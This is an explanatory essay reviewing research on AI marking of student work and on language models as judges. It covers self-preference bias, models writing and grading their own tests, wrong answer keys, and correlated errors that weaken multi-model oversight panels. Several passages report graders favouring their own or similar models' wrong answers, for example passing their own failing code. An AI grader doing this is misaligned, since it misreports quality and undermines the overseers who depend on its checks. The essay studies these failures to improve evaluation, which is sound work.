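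The ETS researchers suggested coaching schools in China might explain part of the difference. Students there memorize long passages, which human raters may recognize as slightly off topic, but e-rater rewards them for being grammatical and well structured. Perelman points to uneven error detection. The classroom version of e-rater catches only about 40% of errors with articles such as "a" and "the", which are common among Mandarin speakers. It is much better at spotting non-standard verb forms, which occur more often in African American English. Both explanations are plausible and compatible. The scoring errors raise one group's scores and lower the other's, so they can partly cancel out in an overall average.

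### Language models as markers in 2026

In May, the University of Cambridge (2026) announced the results of a three-university study of AI marking. The full report, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, covers 761 psychology essays by 125 students, which examiners had already marked in the normal way. The researchers tried 27 prompts each on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, ranging from a bare request to a full rubric with advice about how marks usually spread out. They then kept each model's best prompt and combined the three models' marks.

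| University | Essays | Same degree class as examiner | Average difference (marks out of 100) | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The researchers don't know why the universities differ so much, though the assignments, the students and local marking habits could all contribute. A department in Manchester that adopted AI marking because of the Cambridge results would have been badly misled.

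Like the cautious grader's marks in the earlier example, the models' marks clustered toward the middle. An essay that examiners marked at 75 got several points less from every model, and one they marked at 50 got several points more. The models' marks were 47% to 82% as spread out as the examiners', depending on the model and the university. Explicitly warning against this in the prompt did not fix it.

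The models also gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences or more words connecting ideas. These effects were small, and vocabulary generally had the largest, but the examiners' marks had almost no relationship with any of these features. Page and ETS had deliberately chosen fairly similar proxies. OpRaise used ordinary coursework and exam essays, so its results do not prove that padding a particular essay would raise its mark, but they suggest which features a student might try adding first.

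News reports in August 2026 said that AI marks essays more generously than people do. They were based on *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), a study by Kay, Rutherford and colleagues of 50 essays by first-year bioscience students. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, marked the essays with a rubric under four arrangements. In one, the model marked all 50 essays in a single chat. In two others, the researchers also showed it marks that people had given, with or without the markers' comments.

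The human average was 66.1. The models' average was higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and arrangement, by up to 7.3 marks, although one of those seven differences was small enough to be chance. In the eighth, it was 3.6 marks lower. According to the statistical model that Kay and colleagues fitted, ChatGPT would mark weak essays higher than a person would and strong essays lower. An essay that a person marked at 50 would get about 66 from ChatGPT, and one that a person marked at 80 would get about 67.

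Some of that gap would probably have appeared with a second human marker too. Only one person had marked each essay, and Kay and colleagues chose essays to cover a wide range of those marks. Some of the lowest marks will have come from unusually harsh readings and some of the highest from unusually generous ones, so a second person would tend to mark those essays closer to the middle. But this is unlikely to explain why a difference of 30 marks shrank to about one, unless the human marks were almost random.

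Giving the models marked examples improved their grading only slightly, and not in every case. The models were also much less accurate on individual criteria than on the total. One version of ChatGPT averaged 16.1 marks above the human markers for content in one arrangement and 8 marks below them for presentation in another. Such errors can partly cancel out, so a total can look about right even when the separate marks, which a tutor would use to choose exercises, are wrong.

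### Explicit criteria and matters of judgment

Models agree most with human graders when the rubric specifies exactly what to look for, but human graders also agree most with one another in those cases. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026) compares how four physics instructors and GPT-4o marked handwritten exam answers about a stone thrown from a roof. The instructors' intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for whether a student had recognized constant acceleration and 0.44 for whether the student had identified the right principles. With GPT-4o included, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50.

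Partly right answers were the hardest to grade. The instructors' agreement on them was 0.28 in the first round and 0.89 in the second, which used new answers and a detailed checklist. The study had only 20 answers, and only three of the first ten were in this middle group, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But showing GPT-4o one example of a full-mark answer made its marks for some middling answers much worse. The instructors gave one such answer an average of 14.5 out of 20, while GPT-4o's average was between 3 and 6, depending on the settings.

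Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared five newer models on physics questions, essays and plots, and their title states a similar conclusion, *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*. The pattern has exceptions. Kay and colleagues were surprised to find that ChatGPT's average marks were closer to the human ones on some reflective criteria, such as how well students justified their choices, than on content. A checklist can also raise agreement by leaving out whatever needs judgment, as Khan Academy's item writers did when they told their grader to reject implied reasoning.

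Even with clear criteria, models can differ in how strict they are. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models score 996 short science answers with the same rubric and pass mark. GPT passed 69% of the answers officially labelled correct, while the Chinese model Qianwen passed only 50%. Both models were highly consistent on rescoring. A student with a correct answer could therefore pass or fail depending on which model the school used.

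The most favourable recent result comes from Germany. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on 631 German answers in economics and medicine. They replaced one human marker in each group with a model and checked whether agreement within the group fell. Agreement stayed the same or rose on 91 of 103 criteria with the best combination of model and prompt.

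That is a strong result for models that a university can run on its own computers, but two features of the test make it look better than it is. The figure of 91 describes the best performer, chosen from about 50 combinations for most tasks. The human markers also agreed so little on some criteria that a model could easily fit in with them. On the yes-or-no question of whether an answer about saving energy reached a clear conclusion, the markers, usually three, were unanimous for 29% of answers. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time. Baumartz and colleagues caution that agreement does not make a mark valid.

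### How consistent are people?

These markers had been trained and had discussed trial ratings beforehand, so carelessness alone does not explain their disagreement. According to OpRaise, two people marking the same essay often agree only moderately. At Cambridge, the models' agreement with examiners was close to the level expected between two examiners, but at the other universities it fell below that level. Kay and colleagues concede that their comparison assumes human marks are accurate, and suggest using a consensus of several markers. Attali and Burstein argue that developers who treat human scores as the truth may make their software worse. In their data, e-rater was significantly more reliable than human raters.

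When a model disagrees with an examiner, the examiner may be the one who is wrong. But a university can do more to reduce an examiner's errors. Some examiners are harsher than others, and the same examiner may be tired by the fortieth essay. A second marker will often make different mistakes, so averaging the two marks removes some of the error. Marking again with the same model removes very little. When OpRaise had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave the identical mark 99% of the time and Claude 98%.

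Consistency also makes a grader easier to exploit. A student can rarely ask an examiner to mark ten versions of an essay, but writing software often accepts repeated drafts. If it marks each one, the student can add a paragraph or swap in longer words, see whether the mark goes up, and keep the changes that raise it.

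## When the same model writes the questions and grades the answers

Developers testing an AI model often use the same model, or a closely related one, to grade the answers. Unlike the graders tested on student essays, which marked other people's work, such a grader may favour its own answers (self-preference). If it also wrote the questions, they may happen to suit its strengths.

### Why a model might prefer its own text

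One possible cause is that models recognize what they wrote. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed pairs of news summaries to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In each pair, one summary was by the model being tested and the other was by another model or a person. When asked which was better, the models tended to pick their own. When asked in a separate prompt which summary it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

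The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and found that the better a model was at recognizing its own work, the more it preferred it. They also labelled each summary with its supposed author. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. The labels made no clear difference on the other set or to Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues accept that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

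The other proposed cause is that models favour text they find predictable. Researchers measure predictability with *perplexity*. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. A model writes by choosing tokens it considers likely, so its own text usually has low perplexity. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that model graders favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, whether or not they had written it.

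If predictability is the main cause, hiding the author's name will not help. A grader would also favour related models, which tend to write alike, and perhaps students whose phrasing resembles its own. Predictability and self-recognition could operate together, since a model may recognize its own text partly by how predictable it is.

### Favouritism or better answers?

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, examined this using mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems whose answers they could check for correctness. Each of eleven models compared its own answers with those of seven other models.

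The results for Qwen2.5-72B, a strong open model at the time, seem to support both sides. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a model is right in 960 of 1,000 such comparisons and wrong in 40. If it picks its own answer in 940 of the 960 and 34 of the 40, it is correct in 940 of those 974 choices, or 97%. That record is good for ranking models, but a grader looking for its own weaknesses would miss 34 of the 40 errors that further training should address.

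Essays and open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers need some other measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded all the answers, and three trained people also rated each one. In simplified form, the researchers fitted the equation

grader's score = *a* + *bS* + γ + λ + error,

where *S* is the average human rating, *a* allows for a generally lenient or strict grader, and *b* is how closely the grader follows human opinion. The term γ applies only when the grader wrote the answer, and λ only when another model from the same company's family did. If people rate two answers equally, γ is therefore the bonus the grader gives its own.

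GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a small bonus, two older Claude models gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. GPT and Claude models also favoured other models from their own families. The bonuses were around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but average scores were so close that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about the same amount.

The method depends on the human ratings capturing real differences in quality, because any difference that the grader detects and people miss could be mistaken for self-preference. The raters' agreement was only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they used ratings from unrelated models instead of human ones, which makes this problem less worrying.

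In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection to the earlier studies. A model that can't solve a problem is probably also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. It might pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, and would pick another model's wrong answer just as readily. They therefore replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the grader's choices changed.

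On general knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better answer. It gave other models' wrong answers almost the same probability, so nearly all of its apparent self-preference was due to poor grading. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62% and other models' wrong answers about 43%. Over 37,448 comparisons, poor grading accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. This share varied widely, and poor grading tended to explain less of the self-preference in larger models.

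Chen and colleagues found that asking a grader to reason step by step before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with the control group in place, the benefit of this popular remedy was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased.

Most of these models are now old. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) included GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. Graders were given yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a piece of code passes a particular test. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly say it had passed if the code was its own as if an unrelated model had written it. For ten of the other eleven models, this ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2.

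Some of GPT-5's ratio probably reflects repeated misunderstanding, since a model that misreads a problem while writing the code may well misread it again while grading. Pombal and colleagues controlled for the difficulty of the problems and the quality of the grader, but a misreading peculiar to one model could still affect the ratio.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with criteria written by people, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of models did. The bias was worse for criteria about communication and for criteria that deduct points when met.

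The distinction between favouritism and poor grading matters a great deal for rankings, because a grader that overrates every model's wrong answers equally may still put the models in the right order. The distinction matters less in a closed assessment loop, where the score is supposed to show what one model does not know. If an assistant invents a drug dose and then approves its own answer, it gets credit for knowledge it does not have, whatever the reason.

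### Three models that each came first on their own test

The models discussed so far graded answers to questions that someone else had chosen. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write the test as well. The main task was translating into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little text for models to learn from.

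Each model wrote 200 texts in each language, with instructions to vary the topic, style and length. All three models translated every text. The model that wrote the texts then graded the translations from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the grades into rankings for each text. The table shows the average ranks across the four languages. A rank of 1 is best, and models can tie.

| Test written and graded by | Gemini's rank | GPT's rank | Claude's rank |
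|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first. Claude did so even though both other models' tests ranked it last. A developer choosing a translation model would have chosen differently depending on which model wrote and graded the test.

Xu and colleagues define a model's *self-bias* as its rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests:

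biasᵢ = θᵢᵢ − (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ θᵢₒ, summed over every model *o* other than *i*.

Here θᵢₒ is the average rank that model *i* gets on model *o*'s test, and *n* is the number of models. Claude's average rank is 1.12 on its own test and 1.67 on the other two, so its self-bias is −0.55. A negative value means that a model ranks better on its own test, because lower ranks are better.

To separate writing the tests from grading them, the researchers also used MetricX-QE, an independent program for judging translations, to grade the tests that the models had written. In a third arrangement, people wrote the texts and the models only graded the translations.

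| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote the test and graded it | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Graded only, on human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

Self-bias increased for all three models when the model that wrote the test also graded it, nearly sixfold for Claude. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The comparison with writing alone clearly supports this, but Gemini and GPT were even more biased when they graded human-written texts. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because the texts were different, though it does suggest that having people write the questions would not have solved the problem.

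The formula also exaggerates how much a model gains from its own test, because it uses the other models' tests as a neutral baseline. Suppose three translators are equally good and never tie, so a fair test would give each an average rank of 2. If each model's own test improves its rank to 1.8, the other two fall to 2.1 on that test. The formula then gives a self-bias of −0.3, although each model gained only 0.2 on its own test. Xu and colleagues accept that they measure relative self-preference, not distance from the truth.

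Each model's test favoured that model, partly because the models wrote repetitively in languages they were weak in. Texts by the same model resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on different topics. About 22% of Gemini's texts broke down into heavy repetition, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times. When Gemini translated the text, it skipped the repetition and produced a sensible sentence about using phones for "various other activities". Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at repairing its own broken texts, so faulty questions could raise its score.

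A model may also have avoided writing texts it could not translate. When the models had to write an English translation along with each text, the texts were easier for them to translate. The average error score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73.

More varied questions reduced self-bias to some extent. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers picked the 50 that least resembled the rest. When the independent program graded, every model's self-bias was smaller on these than on its 50 most repetitive texts, and Claude's disappeared. When the models did their own grading, the improvement was smaller for Claude and not statistically significant for GPT.

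Self-bias was generally much smaller in languages the models knew well. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended questions like those people ask chatbots. Gemini's self-bias was −0.018 in English and 0.068 in Korean, and Claude's was 0.005 and −0.038. GPT was an exception, with about −0.21 in both languages and −0.218 in Bemba. Low self-bias can also mean that a test is too easy to separate the models. In Chinese-to-English translation, GPT gave all three translators between 5.98 and 5.99 out of 6.

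The three models also agreed on how to rank weaker models. In Bemba, all three placed Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third. None of them was ranking itself, and the gaps in quality were large. This problem is therefore less of a risk when a developer uses a strong model to compare much weaker ones than when the model compares itself with its closest rivals.

### Mistakes in the answer key

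A test with fixed answers seems safer, because grading needs no judgment. But if the model also writes the answer key, its mistakes can still earn it marks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests with answer keys and compared the results with those on established human-written tests. Their version of self-bias is

(own score ÷ other models' average on its own test) − (own score ÷ other models' average on a human-written test).

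Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test and 72% on a human-written one, while the other models average 70% on both. Its score is 1.14 times their average on its own test and 1.03 times their average on the human-written one, so its self-bias is the difference, about 0.11. A positive figure here means that the model does better on its own test, relative to the other models. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

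Yuan and colleagues then separately estimated the effects of three possible sources of this advantage. A model might write about subjects it handles well, phrase questions in a familiar style, or include its own errors in the answer key. Errors in the key accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The estimates are approximate, partly because the study used another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, instead of human annotators.

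Wrong answer keys help the model that wrote them because it tends to make the same mistakes when it takes the test. o3-mini flagged about 12% of the keys as wrong. If a 100-question test has 12 wrong keys and the model that wrote them repeats its error on eight, it gets eight marks it has not earned, while another model that answers those eight questions correctly loses the marks.

*Silencer* proposes combining questions from several models to reduce this bias. The models rephrase one another's questions and compare answers before settling the key, and tests whose results agree with the combined test get more weight. Across the experiments, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

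Removing the author's advantage raised the share of correct answer keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so most of the errors remained. Much of the improvement came from mixing the tests so that no model sat a test made up entirely of its own questions. That makes a ranking fairer, but a student who took the combined test would still get a wrong answer key on about one question in ten. Models from different companies can also share errors, which mixing their questions would not expose.

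### Simulated students

A developer can test a tutor before students use it by asking a model to play the students. In *Generative-Evaluative Agreement* (2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues examine a system for a Python programming course in which the same model writes assignments, simulates students and grades their code. They propose checking the model's consistency by having it write code as a student with skill level *x* and seeing whether its grading recovers *x*. They call the degree to which it does *generative-evaluative agreement*.

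In one study, researchers created 150 imaginary students, each with a level from 0 to 1 on 24 skills. Posing as each student, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code for six assignments, including deliberate mistakes, and then graded the code in a separate request. This produced 7,788 pairs of intended and awarded levels.

The correlation between the intended levels and the grades was 0.698, so the intended levels explained about half of the variation in the grades. The grades were 0.059 too high on average. When the researchers divided the scale into eight levels, the grade fell in the intended one only 34.8% of the time. Students who were meant to lack a skill entirely got about 0.20 for it, and half of those in the band from 0.60 to 0.70 were graded "Mastered". Errors of this size could send students to the wrong exercises. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded much more leniently.

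Agreement depended heavily on the skill. It was 0.88 for checking a value before storing it, which is visible in the code. It was −0.03 for polymorphism, which lets different kinds of object respond to the same command in their own way. There was also essentially no agreement on three other skills that involve design decisions.

Lee and colleagues argue that this check avoids the closed loop because the intended level is an outside reference point. The check would miss an error only if the writer and the grader had exactly the same misconception. They think this is unlikely, since the two tasks use different prompts and involve different computations.

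The argument is weaker than it looks, because comparing the grade with the intended level reveals only the sum of two errors. Suppose the model writes code for a student at level *x*, but the code's real level is *x* + *g*, where *g* is the writer's error. The grader then adds its own error *e*, so the grade is *x* + *g* + *e*. A single misconception can make the two errors cancel. If the model believes that code really worth 0.6 shows a skill level of 0.9, it will write such code for a student at 0.9, so *g* is −0.3. It will then grade the code at 0.9, so *e* is +0.3. The grade matches *x* exactly, although it is 0.3 too high for the code.

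*Silencer* gives good reason to expect such cases. Its models also wrote answer keys and took tests under different prompts, yet they repeated their mistakes often enough that wrong keys were the largest source of self-bias. The intended level is also less independent of the model than it seems, because a person or program can choose the number 0.9, but the model determines what code at that level looks like.

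The check can still find faults. Disagreement on polymorphism is strong evidence that the writer, the grader or both cannot handle intermediate levels of that skill. Agreement is much less informative. Lee and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, and acknowledge that a distortion shared by the writer and the grader could go undetected.

The check also can't show whether the writer or the grader is at fault. The weakest students' generous grades could come from a lenient grader, or from a writer that cannot produce convincingly bad code. The second explanation is plausible because Song and Hong's simulated adults almost never used the bottom of the scale. Having people score a sample of the code would separate *g* from *e*. Lee and colleagues also recommend a pilot with 10 to 20 real students, because their study had none and real beginners may make mistakes that the model would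 never invent.

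## Why adding a second model removes fewer errors than expected

A developer worried about self-preference, or about a model repeating the errors in its own answer key, can have another company's model check the work. This check is less effective than it would be if the two models made unrelated mistakes, because models from different companies often fail on the same cases. When both accept a faulty answer, nobody has a reason to look at it again.

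### The chance that both graders miss a fault

Suppose each of two graders misses a fault with probability *p*. Let *X* equal 1 if one grader misses a particular fault and 0 if it catches it, and let *Y* record the same for the other grader. Both miss the fault only when *XY* equals 1. The average of *XY* is the product of the separate averages, *p*², plus the covariance of *X* and *Y*. Covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and each standard deviation here is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Therefore

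P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The table shows what happens when each grader misses 10% of faults.

| Correlation between errors | Faults that both miss | Share of one grader's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A second grader is worth having even at a correlation of 0.5, because it cuts the share of faults missed from 10% to 5.5%. But a developer who assumed the graders' errors were independent would report a miss rate of 1%, less than a fifth of the true figure.

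If the graders miss faults at different rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both miss a fault is *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The second grader's accuracy can therefore matter more than its independence from the first. Suppose the main grader misses 10% of faults. Adding a grader that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.2, leaves 4.4% of faults undetected. Adding one that misses only 5% leaves 3.8%, even with a correlation of 0.5.

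A similar calculation shows what a larger panel is worth. If *n* graders' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of their errors has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. For independent graders it would be σ²/*n*. The panel is therefore as steady as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Five graders at a correlation of 0.25 are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 2.5. However many more the developer adds, the panel will never be worth more than 1/ρ, which in this case is four.

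### What panels of models are worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether nine models from seven companies could tell if one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent graders. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the models had erred independently, only about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

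Using models from different companies made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Newer and more accurate models can make even more similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. Two graders that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

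Hossain and colleagues also tested six frontier models together, and found that adding five much weaker open models raised the panel's effective number of independent graders from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

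A panel's value also depends on what it is used for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about two independent votes when each answer counted as right or wrong. When they measured how closely the spread of the models' votes matched the spread of human opinion, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the task.

Some panels benefit more from extra models than others. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes, which raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They used the correct answers to choose the replacements, so a developer copying this method would first need a set of questions with trustworthy answers.

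### Better models make more similar mistakes

Comparing how often models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree on all the questions they both get right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

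κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The researchers calculated observed agreement on a multiple-choice question by multiplying the probabilities that two models gave to each option, then adding up the products. Two models that confidently choose different wrong answers therefore count as disagreeing. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose each question has ten options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.7. They would agree on the correct option with probability 0.49 and on one of the nine wrong options with probability 0.3 × 0.3/9, or 0.01, for a total of 0.50. If their observed agreement is 0.65, their similarity is (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.3.

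Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every grader gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being graded. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right on 71% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B right on 67%, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the same test. A developer who bars a model from grading itself may therefore still get a grader that favours models like itself.

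*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This matters because a developer who compares the models' answers would notice two different wrong answers but not two identical ones.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
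|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

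### Hard questions, wrong keys and shared training

Two graders with nothing else in common will still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the faults are easy to spot and half are hard, and each grader misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Each grader then misses 10% overall, and both miss 1.64%, a correlation of about 0.07. The differences in difficulty would have to be much larger to explain a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5.

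Researchers have found that question difficulty explains only a modest part of why models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, which explained 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel on the main dataset. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each pair was for the weaker models, the average correlation between frontier models hardly changed. But these adjustments would miss any question that is hard for every frontier model without dividing people or being unusually hard for weaker models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models could choose the same one without having learned it from the same source.

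Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem for studies of accurate models, because when the key is wrong, two graders that are both right will appear to share an error. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong and two otherwise independent graders each disagree with the key on 8% of questions. If both answer all the wrongly keyed questions correctly, their apparent correlation will be about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels, which raised the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But the models they tested were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. The result is less reassuring for graders that are right more than 90% of the time.

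Very different kinds of grader can also make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted verdict but writes no text, with three fast, cheap language models on 5,003 judgments for which they had human ratings. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings on graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. The expected rate if the errors were independent was 50.3%, based on how often the language models gave that verdict on similar items. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

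Human raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several raters, so some of these "errors" may be defensible verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, or that the models may share habits from training. They say they cannot separate these explanations with their data. Combining the two kinds of grader added little accuracy. Letting Jev keep its confident verdicts and passing the rest to one of the language models gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even with a cut-off chosen using the correct answers. This arrangement often saved money.

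How a developer should respond depends on why the models make the same errors. A model with different training could help if the errors come from shared training, but not if the question is too hard for any available model. Clearer criteria would help if the models never learned the raters' conventions.

### Errors that no comparison can reveal

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures how often two models both accept a false claim. It tests 15 open models on five datasets, for a total of 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. It uses both the models' yes-or-no answers and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

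With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, yet the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the shared errors came from the term *p*₁*p*₂ in the joint-miss formula, which depends only on how often each model is wrong, so a lower correlation does not reduce it. Some of the models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were also less accurate than average.

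Gorbett and colleagues then looked for shared errors without using an answer key. They showed each model pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent. If two models make this error on the same pairs, their answers look like agreement on the truth, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that no number of unlabelled answers can distinguish the two cases.

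On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of it false. These models answered yes or no without reasoning first, so current systems that reason before answering would probably make fewer mistakes. However, the models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's writing. The study also does not establish whether the models shared misconceptions or were responding to familiar wording.

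### Programs written from one specification

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. They hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more inputs.

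Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, but on some inputs as many as eight failed together. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Some supporters of the voting method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it.

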